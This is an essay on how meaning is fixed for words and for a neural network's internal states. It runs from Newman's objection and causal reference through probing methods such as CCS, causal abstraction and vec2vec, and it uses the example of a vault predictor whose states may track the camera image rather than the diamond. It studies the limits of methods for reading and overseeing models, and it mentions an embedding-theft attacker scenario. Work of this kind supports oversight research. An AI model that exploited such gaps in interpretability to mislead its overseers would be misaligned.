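Naturalness might help with a question about diamonds. Suppose two translation maps fit all the answers that people have given from the vault's video. One assigns "diamond" to states that track diamonds, and the other to states that track whatever makes the camera show one. Diamonds have a short description in chemistry, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Diamonds, glass fakes, a photograph in front of the lens and a tampered cable can all make the camera show a diamond, but they have little in common. A rule that favours natural properties would therefore favour the first map, which is the intended one.

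"Vault" is a harder case, since a room is a vault partly because people built it or use it to keep things safe. A definition in physical terms would have to cover all of that. The signal from one particular camera might well be easier to define, so the same rule could favour the wrong map. For "corset", the more natural category might be any stiff garment that squeezes the torso, which would include a medical back brace. But someone who asks whether there is a corset in the wardrobe isn't asking about back braces. Schwarz makes a similar point with an invented word, "poiu", which applies to the number 7 and to members of the Bush administration. It would be strange if the word meant only the members of the administration just because they form a more natural class.

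A translator also has to know what the machine's states track before comparing how natural those things are. Natural properties such as charge belong to the world, and nothing about them indicates which of the machine's variables represent them. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many different learning systems will arrive at the same concepts, so there is at least probably a state for "diamond" to find. Using English as the standard would make "vault" and "corset" perfectly eligible, but the person at the monitor could apply that standard only to states already described in English.

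## Fixing reference by causal connection

Lewis's natural properties are eligible to be the meanings of words whether or not anyone has come across them. On a causal theory of reference, what a word means depends instead on how people came to use it. On this view, "radium" means radium because radium played a part in how chemists came to use the word, and it would still mean radium even if much of what they said about the element was wrong.

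The best-known theory of this kind is Saul Kripke's. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* divides it into two parts. First, someone names a thing by pointing to it or describing it. Then the name spreads from speaker to speaker. A new speaker only has to hear the name and intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention.

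Koch imagines a woman, Martha, who has had no access to news for years. She first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Her only belief about him is false, and the description "not born in the United States" fits billions of other people. But when Martha asks whether Obama is still alive, she is asking about Obama.

### Why a matching list does not qualify

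Even if the lamps run on batteries and neither hidden object is charged, Newman's construction makes the lamp theory true by letting "charged" apply to object 1 and "connected" stand for the pairs (1, A) and (1, B).

Suppose that electricians first used "connected" for things they had joined with wires, and "charged" for things that gave them shocks. On a causal theory of reference, the words keep these meanings when someone applies them to hidden objects. The two pairs fit the theory about the hidden objects, but they played no part in how anyone came to use "connected", so the word does not stand for them and the theory about the hidden objects is false.

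This kind of account meets both of Newman's conditions for a helpful class of relations. Causal relations can involve things that nobody perceives, since an unseen object can give someone a shock. And logic guarantees that some relation on enough objects has the required structure, but not that this relation had anything to do with people's words. Unlike with Newman's causal proximity, people don't need to grasp the causal relation directly, since Martha doesn't need to know how Obama's name reached her.

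A causal theory assumes that causation is more than a set of ordered pairs. So a causal theorist exempts one relation from Newman's argument, whereas Lewis exempted a whole class of properties.

### Causes and sentences about causes

When Putnam dismissed a causal condition on reference as "just more theory", Lewis replied that the condition itself has to hold. Suppose people have said "charged" twice, on Monday and on Tuesday, and object 1 had nothing to do with either remark. If "charged" is interpreted as referring to object 1, the sentence "The charged object causes people to say 'charged'" is still true as long as "causes" stands for two pairs, object 1 with Monday's remark and object 1 with Tuesday's. This interpretation fails Lewis's condition because object 1 did not actually cause either remark.

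But the list does not make object 1 a cause, because people would have made the same two remarks even if somebody had thrown object 1 away on Sunday. Causal connections depend on facts of this kind, which reinterpreting a sentence does not change.

The difference is easy to miss because a description can mention causes. For example, "Peano" could mean "the person whose naming led to my use of 'Peano'". This works for a single name if "naming" and "led to" already have their meanings. If all words got their meanings from such descriptions at once, "led to" would be as open to reinterpretation as "Peano".

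Koch discusses Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. Descriptions therefore help fix what a name refers to, but they do not have to be true of the referent. If a village's stories about "Old Tom" come mostly from what one man did, the name refers to him, even if the stories have become so distorted that they fit his brother better.

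### Ants, Luke and language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. A model trained only on text has processed many sentences about diamonds but has had no sensory contact with them, so if its word "diamond" refers to diamonds, the causal connection presumably runs through the people who wrote the text.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from an example of Putnam's. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." A friend, Luke, reads the same sentence in a mistaken article and sends it as a text message. Gödel proved the result, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have not said anything. Luke knows nothing else about Peano and could not tell him from Gödel. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because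 its history leads back to him.

A model trained on the same article gets the word from the same source. Sceptics object that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the form of a symbol does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history of use, which can connect them to things even if the model has no access to that history. They do not claim to have proved that the model's words refer. A speaker may also need an implicit intention to follow a community's usage, of the kind a small child has. They leave open whether a model can have one.

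Koch thinks a language model's names can refer even if the model has no intentions, and assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states at all. Kripke requires speakers who learn a name to intend to keep its reference, so that its later use continues its earlier use. Training ensures this continuity in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as the training texts use them. Koch argues that once a speaker has learned a name, the name keeps its reference unless the speaker intends to change it, which a model without intentions cannot do.

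This handles the aardvark case well. But text-prediction training directly ensures only that the model continues patterns in which words follow which. Koch's argument still depends on the causal history also passing on what the words refer to.

### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues that history does not generally determine reference, even for people. He relies on the view that an explanation has to account for why one thing is true rather than another. For example, to explain why John rather than José has a disease, we need a cause that was present in John's case and absent in José's.

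Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The history of the word "water" can explain why it refers on Earth to H₂O rather than XYZ, because people on Earth never came across XYZ. But it cannot explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Water contains oxygen, so whenever people used the word in the presence of water, oxygen was also present, and the word's history leads back to both.

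Ostertag considers whether people could defer to chemists, who handle oxygen separately. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which is not pure H₂O. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, while one who is studying isotope effects may not. Somebody would have to choose which of these uses counts, and it is hard to see how to do that without the beliefs and intentions that the simple appeal to history was meant to avoid. Ostertag objects only to treating history as enough for reference, and he accepts that models' words could refer if models can have the right intentions or if reference does not require deference.

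He seems to be right, but this does not make "water" hopelessly ambiguous. A person who uses the word will deny that air is water, although air contains oxygen. This is a fact about how she connects words, and a language model can learn such connections. The connections alone do not solve Newman's problem, since they are just more structure. But if history has narrowed the candidates to a few, such as H₂O and oxygen, the connections may be enough to choose between them.

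### The case that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only if someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. Suppose that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that it is a baseball bat and naturally assumes she means that. Yet what she said seems false, because she meant the animal. So her intention helps to determine what "bat" means here, even though the context suggests a baseball bat.

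They add that a model starts with the same vector, or list of numbers, for both senses of "bat", so its internal workings cannot supply the missing intention. This is less convincing, because the model then processes the word together with its context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on the language model BERT in which the vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. The clusters show that the model can distinguish the senses, but not that it intends anything.

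Hattiangadi and Schoubye's stronger argument is that "not every effect of a cause is a representation of its cause." A dropped hammer can crack a tile, but the tile doesn't refer to whoever dropped the hammer. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply a theory like Evans's to AI systems. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Cappelen and Dever first need to show that the system holds information about the source, not just that the source affected it.

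Structure alone cannot fix what a term means. An AND-gate, for example, is a circuit whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its values could stand for true and false, bright and dim, or nothing at all. Even if they stand for true and false, the circuit means "and" only when 1 stands for true. If 1 stands for false, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same circuit means "or".

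They also imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistics, a model trained on either would learn the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and give the same outputs. Causal theorists can accept this, because they already hold that people on Twin Earth could be just like people on Earth and still mean something else by "water". The example is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to learn what a model's states mean from its weights alone.

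### Output words and internal states

The debate often conflates whether a model's words refer with whether its internal states do. Mandelkern and Linzen address only the words, while *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) covers both. The question about internal states matters more for the vault. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke has no idea who Peano was, so a word's reference may reveal very little about the speaker. Similarly, a machine could print "The diamond is in the vault" and refer to the diamond, even though the state that produced the sentence tracks only the camera's picture. The predictor in the vault outputs video anyway, so its states do not inherit a reference from English.

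In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) compares five positions on language models and proposes a sixth. He distinguishes referring to things in the world from grasping how words relate to each other, such as knowing that a car is a vehicle.

| Position | Relations between words | Reference to things |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | no |
| Word relations only | yes | no |
| Internal world models | yes | yes, because the model's internal structure resembles what it is about |
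| Chains of communication | yes | yes, because the training text connects the model to things |
| Chatbots only | yes | only in models trained on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | yes | yes, through both internal structure and external causes |

Mandelkern, Linzen and Koch rely on chains of communication to fix reference. Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist standpoint in *On the referential capacity of language models*. Søgaard counts Baggio and Murphy among those who accept only relations between words.

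Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model so good at dialogue that further training changes none of its parameters. The resulting chatbot would be identical to the original model, yet on this view only the chatbot would refer, which he finds absurd. This is a weak argument about reference, since identical speakers on Earth and Twin Earth refer to different liquids. It is stronger as an argument about what the models understand.

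The same is true of his argument that chains of communication are too permissive. Suppose that two models learn to complete "Benny slams the …" with "door", one by associating "door" with slamming and the other by associating it with Benny. Their training text is the same, so a theory based only on history gives no grounds for saying that one understands the sentence better. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, because they claim only that the word "door" refers to doors in both cases. But someone who wants to translate a model's states needs to know about this kind of difference.

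For internal states, Søgaard draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who requires three things beyond a matching pattern. The system must be sensitive to the relations among its states, the corresponding relations in the world must matter for its task, and the match between them must explain how the system succeeds at that task. This excludes a match made up by listing pairs, because such a list does not explain any success. In the vault example, though, the predictor's task is to predict video. A state that tracks the diamond and a state that tracks the picture would both help with this, so both could meet Shea's requirement.

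### Choosing a link in the chain

Suppose someone asks the person at the monitor whether the diamond is in the vault, and she answers "yes". The diamond reflects light into the camera, the camera produces a picture, the picture makes her believe the diamond is there, and the belief leads her to answer. Each of these is a cause of her "yes", so a rule that a word means whatever causes people to use it leaves at least four candidate meanings.

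People can tell the candidates apart by interfering with the chain. In the table below, the viewer believes what she sees on the screen unless somebody tells her otherwise.

| Intervention | Diamond in the vault | Diamond-like light from the pedestal | Diamond on the screen | Viewer believes it is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Swap the diamond for a perfect glass fake | no | yes | yes | yes |
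| Cover the camera | yes | yes | no | no |
| Falsely tell the viewer that the picture is an old recording and the diamond is gone | yes | yes | yes | no |

No two columns are the same. If a state of the machine changes when somebody swaps the diamond but not in the other two cases, it does not track the light, the picture or the viewer's belief. A state that changes in none of these cases might track the light or something irrelevant, such as the temperature of the vault. Turning off the lamp would help to show which.

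This test works only if the machine has some evidence of the swap. If a weight sensor under the pedestal detects the fake, a state that tracks the diamond can change. If every sensor gives the same reading for the fake as for the diamond, no state will change. Perhaps the state means "diamond" and the machine is mistaken, or perhaps it means "something that looks and weighs like a diamond" and the machine is correct. The causal facts are the same either way, so anyone who prefers the first interpretation must explain why the machine is mistaken, for example by appealing to what the state is for. But the developers trained the predictor to predict video, so this appeal may not support the first interpretation.

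Any finite set of tests also fails to distinguish some candidates. Replacing the diamond with glass removes both the diamond and its carbon, so that test cannot distinguish them, which is Ostertag's problem about oxygen. Replacing the diamond with graphite would distinguish them, since graphite is carbon but not diamond. It is harder to distinguish "the diamond is in the vault" from "a careful inspector would conclude that it is", because they differ in truth value only when something fools the inspector. A similar difficulty arises when people train a translator on their own answers.

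Predictions also complicate a causal account, because the machine can represent a theft that will happen in an hour, but that theft cannot cause the machine's present state. The state and the theft do have common causes, such as the robber's present position, and testers can change that position to see whether the prediction changes. A causal account therefore has to connect the state to the diamond through these common causes or through past dealings with diamonds.

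The viewer's corrections are better evidence of what her word "diamond" means than the interventions, which show only what a state tracks. If she learns that someone had swapped the diamond, she will take back her "yes". If she learns that someone had merely covered the camera, she will say the diamond was there all along. So she was talking about the diamond and not the picture, although every link in the causal chain helped to cause her answer.

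### Perception as a direct relation

Some philosophers would not start from a chain of causes. Eilan (2013), in *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception*, extends Newman's objection to every causal theory of perception. She argues that anyone who holds such a theory has to give up at least one of three claims:

- The state of mind-independent objects makes our perceptual judgements true or false.
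- The concepts in these judgements refer to intrinsic properties of those objects, which they have independently of any mind.
- Experience gives us knowledge of these properties.

Eilan keeps all three and rejects the causal theory. On her relational account, perceiving is a relation to the object itself, so a person does not have to infer what an unknown cause is like from its effect. Someone who looks at the diamond in the vault is aware of the diamond. Light still has to reach her eyes, but her experience is about the diamond rather than the light.

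This would fix the meaning of "diamond" more firmly than Russell allowed, because people would know more than just the structure of the things they see. But causes seem hard to leave out. If two identical diamonds lie in two identical vaults, the natural way to identify the one she sees is as the one that reflected light into her eyes. It is also unclear whether the person at the monitor perceives the diamond or only a picture of it. And even if Eilan is right about human perception, the person would still have to find out which of the machine's states track the diamond she has in mind.

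## Mapping a neural network to human concepts with an unrestricted map

The person at the monitor could let a computer search for the states that track the diamond. She would write down a condition that the right map from states to words must meet, and a training process would look for a map that meets it. Machine-learning researchers have tried this with two quite different conditions, and other researchers then proved that each excludes very little.

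### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, without asking people which statements are true. A language model turns each text into activations, long lists of numbers. Burns and colleagues searched these numbers for truth with a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They expected few other features in a language model to be consistent in this way.

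CCS turns each yes/no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the activations, gives each text a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the number for "Yes" and p⁻ the number for "No", training tries to make this loss as small as possible across all the pairs:

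(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For example, if the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method normalises the activations first, because otherwise the probe could just detect whether a text ends in "Yes".

But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no feature of the questions meets this condition perfectly. For example, a probe can track whether the question mentions an animal. It gives 1 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0 to "Are cats mammals? No". For "Is Paris in France?", which mentions no animal, it gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". The numbers in each pair add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero. In general, for any feature h whose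 value is 0 or 1, we can set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Ten questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such features, and only one of them equals 1 exactly when the right answer is "yes".

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem. For any probe and any set of questions, we can replace both numbers in each question's pair with one minus the number, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The loss stays the same if its second term is corrected to treat 0 and 1 alike. So for every other feature, a probe that tracks the truth has a counterpart that tracks that feature with the same loss.

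The theorems show only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and the simple probes that CCS uses might be unable to express them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. One tested whether probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could tell whether a film review is positive. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and trained 50 probes from different random starting points. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", with 100% accuracy.

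Such prompts are artificial, but a more realistic version had the same result. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a probe might instead have detected whether the answer was the same word Alice used. They still doubt that more consistency conditions would help, because a model that predicts internet text probably represents what many different people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. In the vault example, "The camera will show the diamond" and "The camera will not show the diamond" are also opposites, so CCS could find what the camera will show instead of whether the diamond is there.

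Later work explains why CCS often succeeds anyway. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with one term of the loss at a time, on five datasets where CCS works well. The consistency term alone gave average accuracies of 60 to 70%, while the other term alone gave 81 to 100%. The other term favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, and truth is likely to be such a direction if the two texts in each pair differ mainly in truth. CCS did much worse on datasets that do not isolate a single feature in this way, with an accuracy of 54% on one of them. So the consistency term, which was supposed to use negation to pick out truth, contributed less to CCS's success than the way people had built the pairs.

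Newer methods that also avoid labels are more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 90.9% accuracy for its own method and 63% for CCS. However, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets make such methods look better than they are. They built three kinds of dataset, in which some other feature is more prominent than truth, the right answers are unbalanced, or some questions have no clear answer. None of the methods they tested did reliably well on any of the three.

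### Checking a map by intervening

CCS only reads a network's activations. Researchers using other methods change the activations and observe the effect on the output, much as testers could swap the diamond or cover the camera.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds next to two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square next to a smile and a frown. It is "no" for two diamonds next to a smile and a frown. One way to solve the task is to compare the pictures in the first pair to get a result M₁, compare those in the second pair to get M₂, and then compare M₁ with M₂.

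To find out whether a neural network solves the task in this way, we have to find M₁ and M₂ inside it. This is easy in a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. Each picture is a 0 or a 1, written x₁ to x₄, and two of the network's hidden units compute

u = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and v = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Both units are 0 if the first two pictures match, and if they differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. So M₁ is "yes" exactly when u = v. Another two units do the same for the last two pictures.

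We can test this map by moving part of one computation into another. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the network outputs "no", because only the first pair matches. We then run the network on this input again, but replace u and v with their values from the input 0, 1, 0, 0, where the first pair does not match. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "yes", and it does. This kind of swap is called an *interchange intervention*. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Roughly, an algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if some map takes the network's states to the algorithm's states, and changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

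Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own set of units. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. They make the swap in this new list and then convert it back to activations. Suppose a layer has two units, and the alignment map replaces their values with the sum and the difference. One input gives (3, 5), with sum 8 and difference −2, and another gives (5, 1), with sum 6 and difference 4. If M₁ corresponds to the difference, we keep the first input's sum, 8, take the second input's difference, 4, and convert back to get (6, 2). The rest of the network then runs on these activations, although perhaps no input would ever have produced them.

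This map is linear, since each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

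- The inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- No two inputs put a layer into the same state, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network is big enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for each of the algorithm's variables to have a place of its own, with some room to spare in each layer.
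- The network solves the task.

A case with 16 inputs shows how the proof works. Suppose that each of the four pictures is 0 or 1, and that a layer has a different state for each of the 16 combinations. If we number the inputs from 1 to 16, the alignment map turns the layer's state for input 5 into the pair (5, 5), its state for input 9 into (9, 9), and so on. The first number in each pair stands for M₁. It identifies the whole input, so it determines whether the first two pictures match.

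If we take M₁ from input 9 and everything else from input 5, we get (9, 5). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which state of the layer the map converts it back to. We choose one from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires after this swap. Each of the 16 × 15 = 240 mixed pairs needs its own state, and there are enough states because activations can be any real numbers. The network then passes every test because we put the right answers into the map when we built it.

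This construction hardly uses the fact that M₁ compares the first two pictures. If pictures can only be 0 or 1, another algorithm also solves the task. It compares the first picture with the third and the second with the fourth, and then compares the two results. Both algorithms output "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. The theorem provides a map for this algorithm too, so if a network meets the assumptions, we can't tell from the tests which pictures it compares.

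The second assumption matters because an unrestricted map can produce any variable, but only if the network has kept the information that variable depends on. Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network does not meet this assumption, because u and v are both 0 whether the first two pictures are 0, 0 or 1, 1. The hidden units do not carry enough information to compare the first picture with the third, so no map can find that comparison in them.

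### How close this is to Newman's theorem

Newman showed that any collection with enough members has a relation with whatever structure we choose. In Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the layer's states take the place of the members, and there are enough of them if each input produces a different state. In both cases, we copy the chosen structure onto the members or states, whatever they are like.

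But Sutter and colleagues hold more fixed than Newman did. Their map cannot reinterpret the network's inputs, and it must treat the network's most probable answer as the algorithm's answer. This rules out from the start any algorithm that gives wrong answers to real questions. In this respect, their result is closer to Ketland's theorem, which holds the observation words fixed.

The tests also go beyond what actually happens, since the network has to give the right answer after every swap. This requirement resembles Melia and Saatsi's proposal to add "it is physically necessary that" to a Ramsey sentence, and it fails for a similar reason. An alignment map can contain a separate entry for each possible swap, just as a property could consist of a separate list of objects for each possible situation.

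The analogy is also limited because a relation in extension exists as soon as the objects do, whereas somebody has to train an alignment map on examples and run it on a computer. We can therefore ask how complicated the map needs to be and whether it works on examples that were not used to train it, questions that do not arise in Newman's theorem.

### Networks that had learned nothing

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anybody could find it. To test whether training would find one, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The first left the activations unchanged, the second was linear, and the third was a reversible neural network, which they could make more complex by adding layers.

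The researchers first tested a small three-layer network that solved the task with two pairs more than 99% of the time. Each picture was represented by a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs fitted the early layers much better than the third, which might suggest that the network makes its comparisons early. With the non-linear map, this difference disappeared and accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Their most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy even on an untrained network of the same kind, with random weights.

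For one algorithm, which copies the first picture into a variable and computes the answer from there, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the information but the map was too small to use it.

The second task, indirect object identification, used language models. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet the non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when the weights were random. For the two smallest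 models, its accuracy was lower after training.

A network with random weights has not learned anything about Juana and Kristi. But it scrambles each sentence in its own way, and an alignment map with enough layers can learn to unscramble it, compute who gave the mango to whom, and set the activations so that the network outputs the right name. The variable is then in the map, not the model. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these cases. The experiments therefore show that the problem extends beyond the cases covered by the proof.

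The largest model began to get the answers right after about 3,000 training steps. An alignment map with eight layers worked almost perfectly throughout training, so its success doesn't show what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers worked perfectly only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

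Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow every map, they can find any variable they look for.

### Does a rock add numbers?

Philosophers knew of this difficulty long before anyone trained an alignment map. On a simple view of computation, a physical system runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's states so that they occur in the right order. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 11, 12 and then 13 degrees. We can pair these four states with the four steps of a program that adds 2 and 3, so on this view the rock is adding 2 and 3. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used *triviality arguments* of this kind against simple accounts of computation.

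David Chalmers replied that, to run a program, a system must have a separate part for each part of the program's state, and these parts must affect each other as the program requires. The system would also have to behave correctly in situations that never arise. The rock fails because nobody can give it 2 and 4 and get 6. This seemed a good answer for years. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because a network with an unrestricted map passes causal tests that the rock would fail.

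Geiger and colleagues nevertheless accept the conclusion. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if some alignment map, however strange, makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Anyone with the map can control the network exactly as the algorithm specifies, and can change one variable without disturbing the others. That is enough for an account of causal explanation concerned only with this kind of control. But they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm explains much. People want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, and a strange map may be useless for that.

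This reply makes triviality less of a problem, but anyone who accepts it has to give up on using implementation alone to find out what a state means. If every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, then the person at the monitor learns very little from hearing that "the network implements an algorithm that checks where the diamond is", and she also needs a reason to prefer one map to another.

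Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly difficult to learn, even with reversible networks of several layers. This matches the results for the algorithm that copies the first picture, but not for the others, for which the learned maps were often close to perfect.

### Allowing only linear maps

The usual argument for linear maps is that the rest of the network has to use the information too. If a weighted sum is enough to read a variable from a layer, later layers can read it easily. The evidence for linear maps so far is fairly good. Geiger and colleagues report that rotating the activations was enough to find the comparisons in a network trained on the two-pair task. When they wrote, they knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly.

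Some smaller recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, learn to repeat it by storing each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size. If the same symbol occurs twice, both copies lie on one line, and a linear map cannot separate them. So the restriction to linear maps depends on an assumption about how a network stores information, which may not be true of every network. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favor the restriction when they saw the accuracy of linear maps rise with the language model's performance, but they say they could not turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

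Restricting the map to linear functions also doesn't determine which variable somebody means. The probes that learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" were linear. If a machine stores the diamond's position and the camera's picture in equally simple ways, linear maps will recover both.

### Penalising complicated maps

Researchers could prefer simpler maps instead of banning non-linear ones. People who train probes have argued about this for years, because a powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network. Sutter and colleagues list several proposals: checking how well the probe memorises, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or choosing the probe with the shortest description. None of these settled how complex a probe should be.

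The language-model results suggest a partial answer, which is to compare each map with the same kind of map on an untrained network. A one-layer map that works only after training is some evidence that training produced the variable, but an eight-layer map that works on both networks is not. We can make this comparison without deciding in advance how complex is too complex, though it still depends on how we measure complexity. A map that takes many layers in one kind of network might take few in another, just as the length of a definition depends on the language.

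Even a simple map can be the wrong one. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the two-pair task with two intermediate variables: D₁ records whether the first two pictures match, and D₂ contains the final answer. No part of the circuit stores M₂, the comparison of the last two pictures. But M₂ is "yes" exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree, so a map can match the circuit to the usual algorithm by adding one comparison. Many people would deny that the circuit follows that algorithm, yet a penalty on complexity would hardly count against this map. A linear map could not recover M₂, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂, even with a constant added, is 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ.

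The intended map also need not be the simpler one. For the vault, a map to the camera's picture may well be simpler than a map to the diamond, since the machine's task is to predict the picture. Preferring simpler maps may help to exclude those that contain their own table of answers, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between two things that the machine tracks.

### Testing on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on how well an explanation predicts behaviour beyond the examples already seen. Suppose a child can do the two-pair task with shapes and faces, and the proposed explanation is that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. If that is right, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong, or at least too general.

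New pictures can also distinguish the two algorithms that agreed when every picture was 0 or 1. Given two diamonds, a smile and a frown, the first algorithm compares the diamonds with each other and the smile with the frown. Only one pair matches, so it outputs "no". The second algorithm compares one diamond with the smile and the other with the frown. Neither pair matches, so it outputs "yes". A network's output for these four pictures is evidence about which comparison it makes, evidence that thousands of swaps with 0s and 1s could not have provided.

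When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. We would expect this if the map had learned how to handle particular names rather than where the model represents who gave what to whom. But the maps for networks with random weights did well on new sentences when the names had appeared in training. A test on new inputs is therefore informative only to the extent that the inputs differ from the training data, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

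This limit is the best justified of the three, because a map that stops working on new inputs is no use for asking new questions. But it still cannot separate two maps that agree on every input anyone can check. A map that follows the diamond and a map that follows the picture could both carry over to other vaults, cameras and jewels.

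## Matching two systems' representations by their similarities

A method from 2025 matches the internal representations of two AI systems without any examples of which item in one corresponds to which item in the other, and under good conditions most of its matches are correct. This looks like a counterexample to Newman, because researchers can find almost any variable in a network if they allow a complicated enough map, which makes matching structure to structure seem hopeless.

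### Translating vectors without a dictionary

An embedding model turns a text into a vector of several hundred numbers, and training puts texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two models can both place a soup recipe closer to a stew recipe than to a tax form, even if the vector one model gives each text is completely different from the vector the other gives it.

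Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of vectors, but not the texts or the model that produced them. The attacker knows that the texts are in English, and uses a different model to produce vectors from other English texts. Earlier researchers had matched word vectors across languages, but typically with overlapping vocabularies, so that most words had a counterpart. Here the two sets of vectors come from different texts, so none of the stolen vectors has an exact counterpart in the attacker's set.

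Their method, vec2vec, trains a neural network to translate vectors from one model's space to the other's and back, by way of a shared intermediate space. Training pushes the network towards four conditions:

- Another network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
- A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own should come back unchanged.
- A vector that travels to the other model's space and back should also come back unchanged.
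- The similarities among vectors should survive translation.

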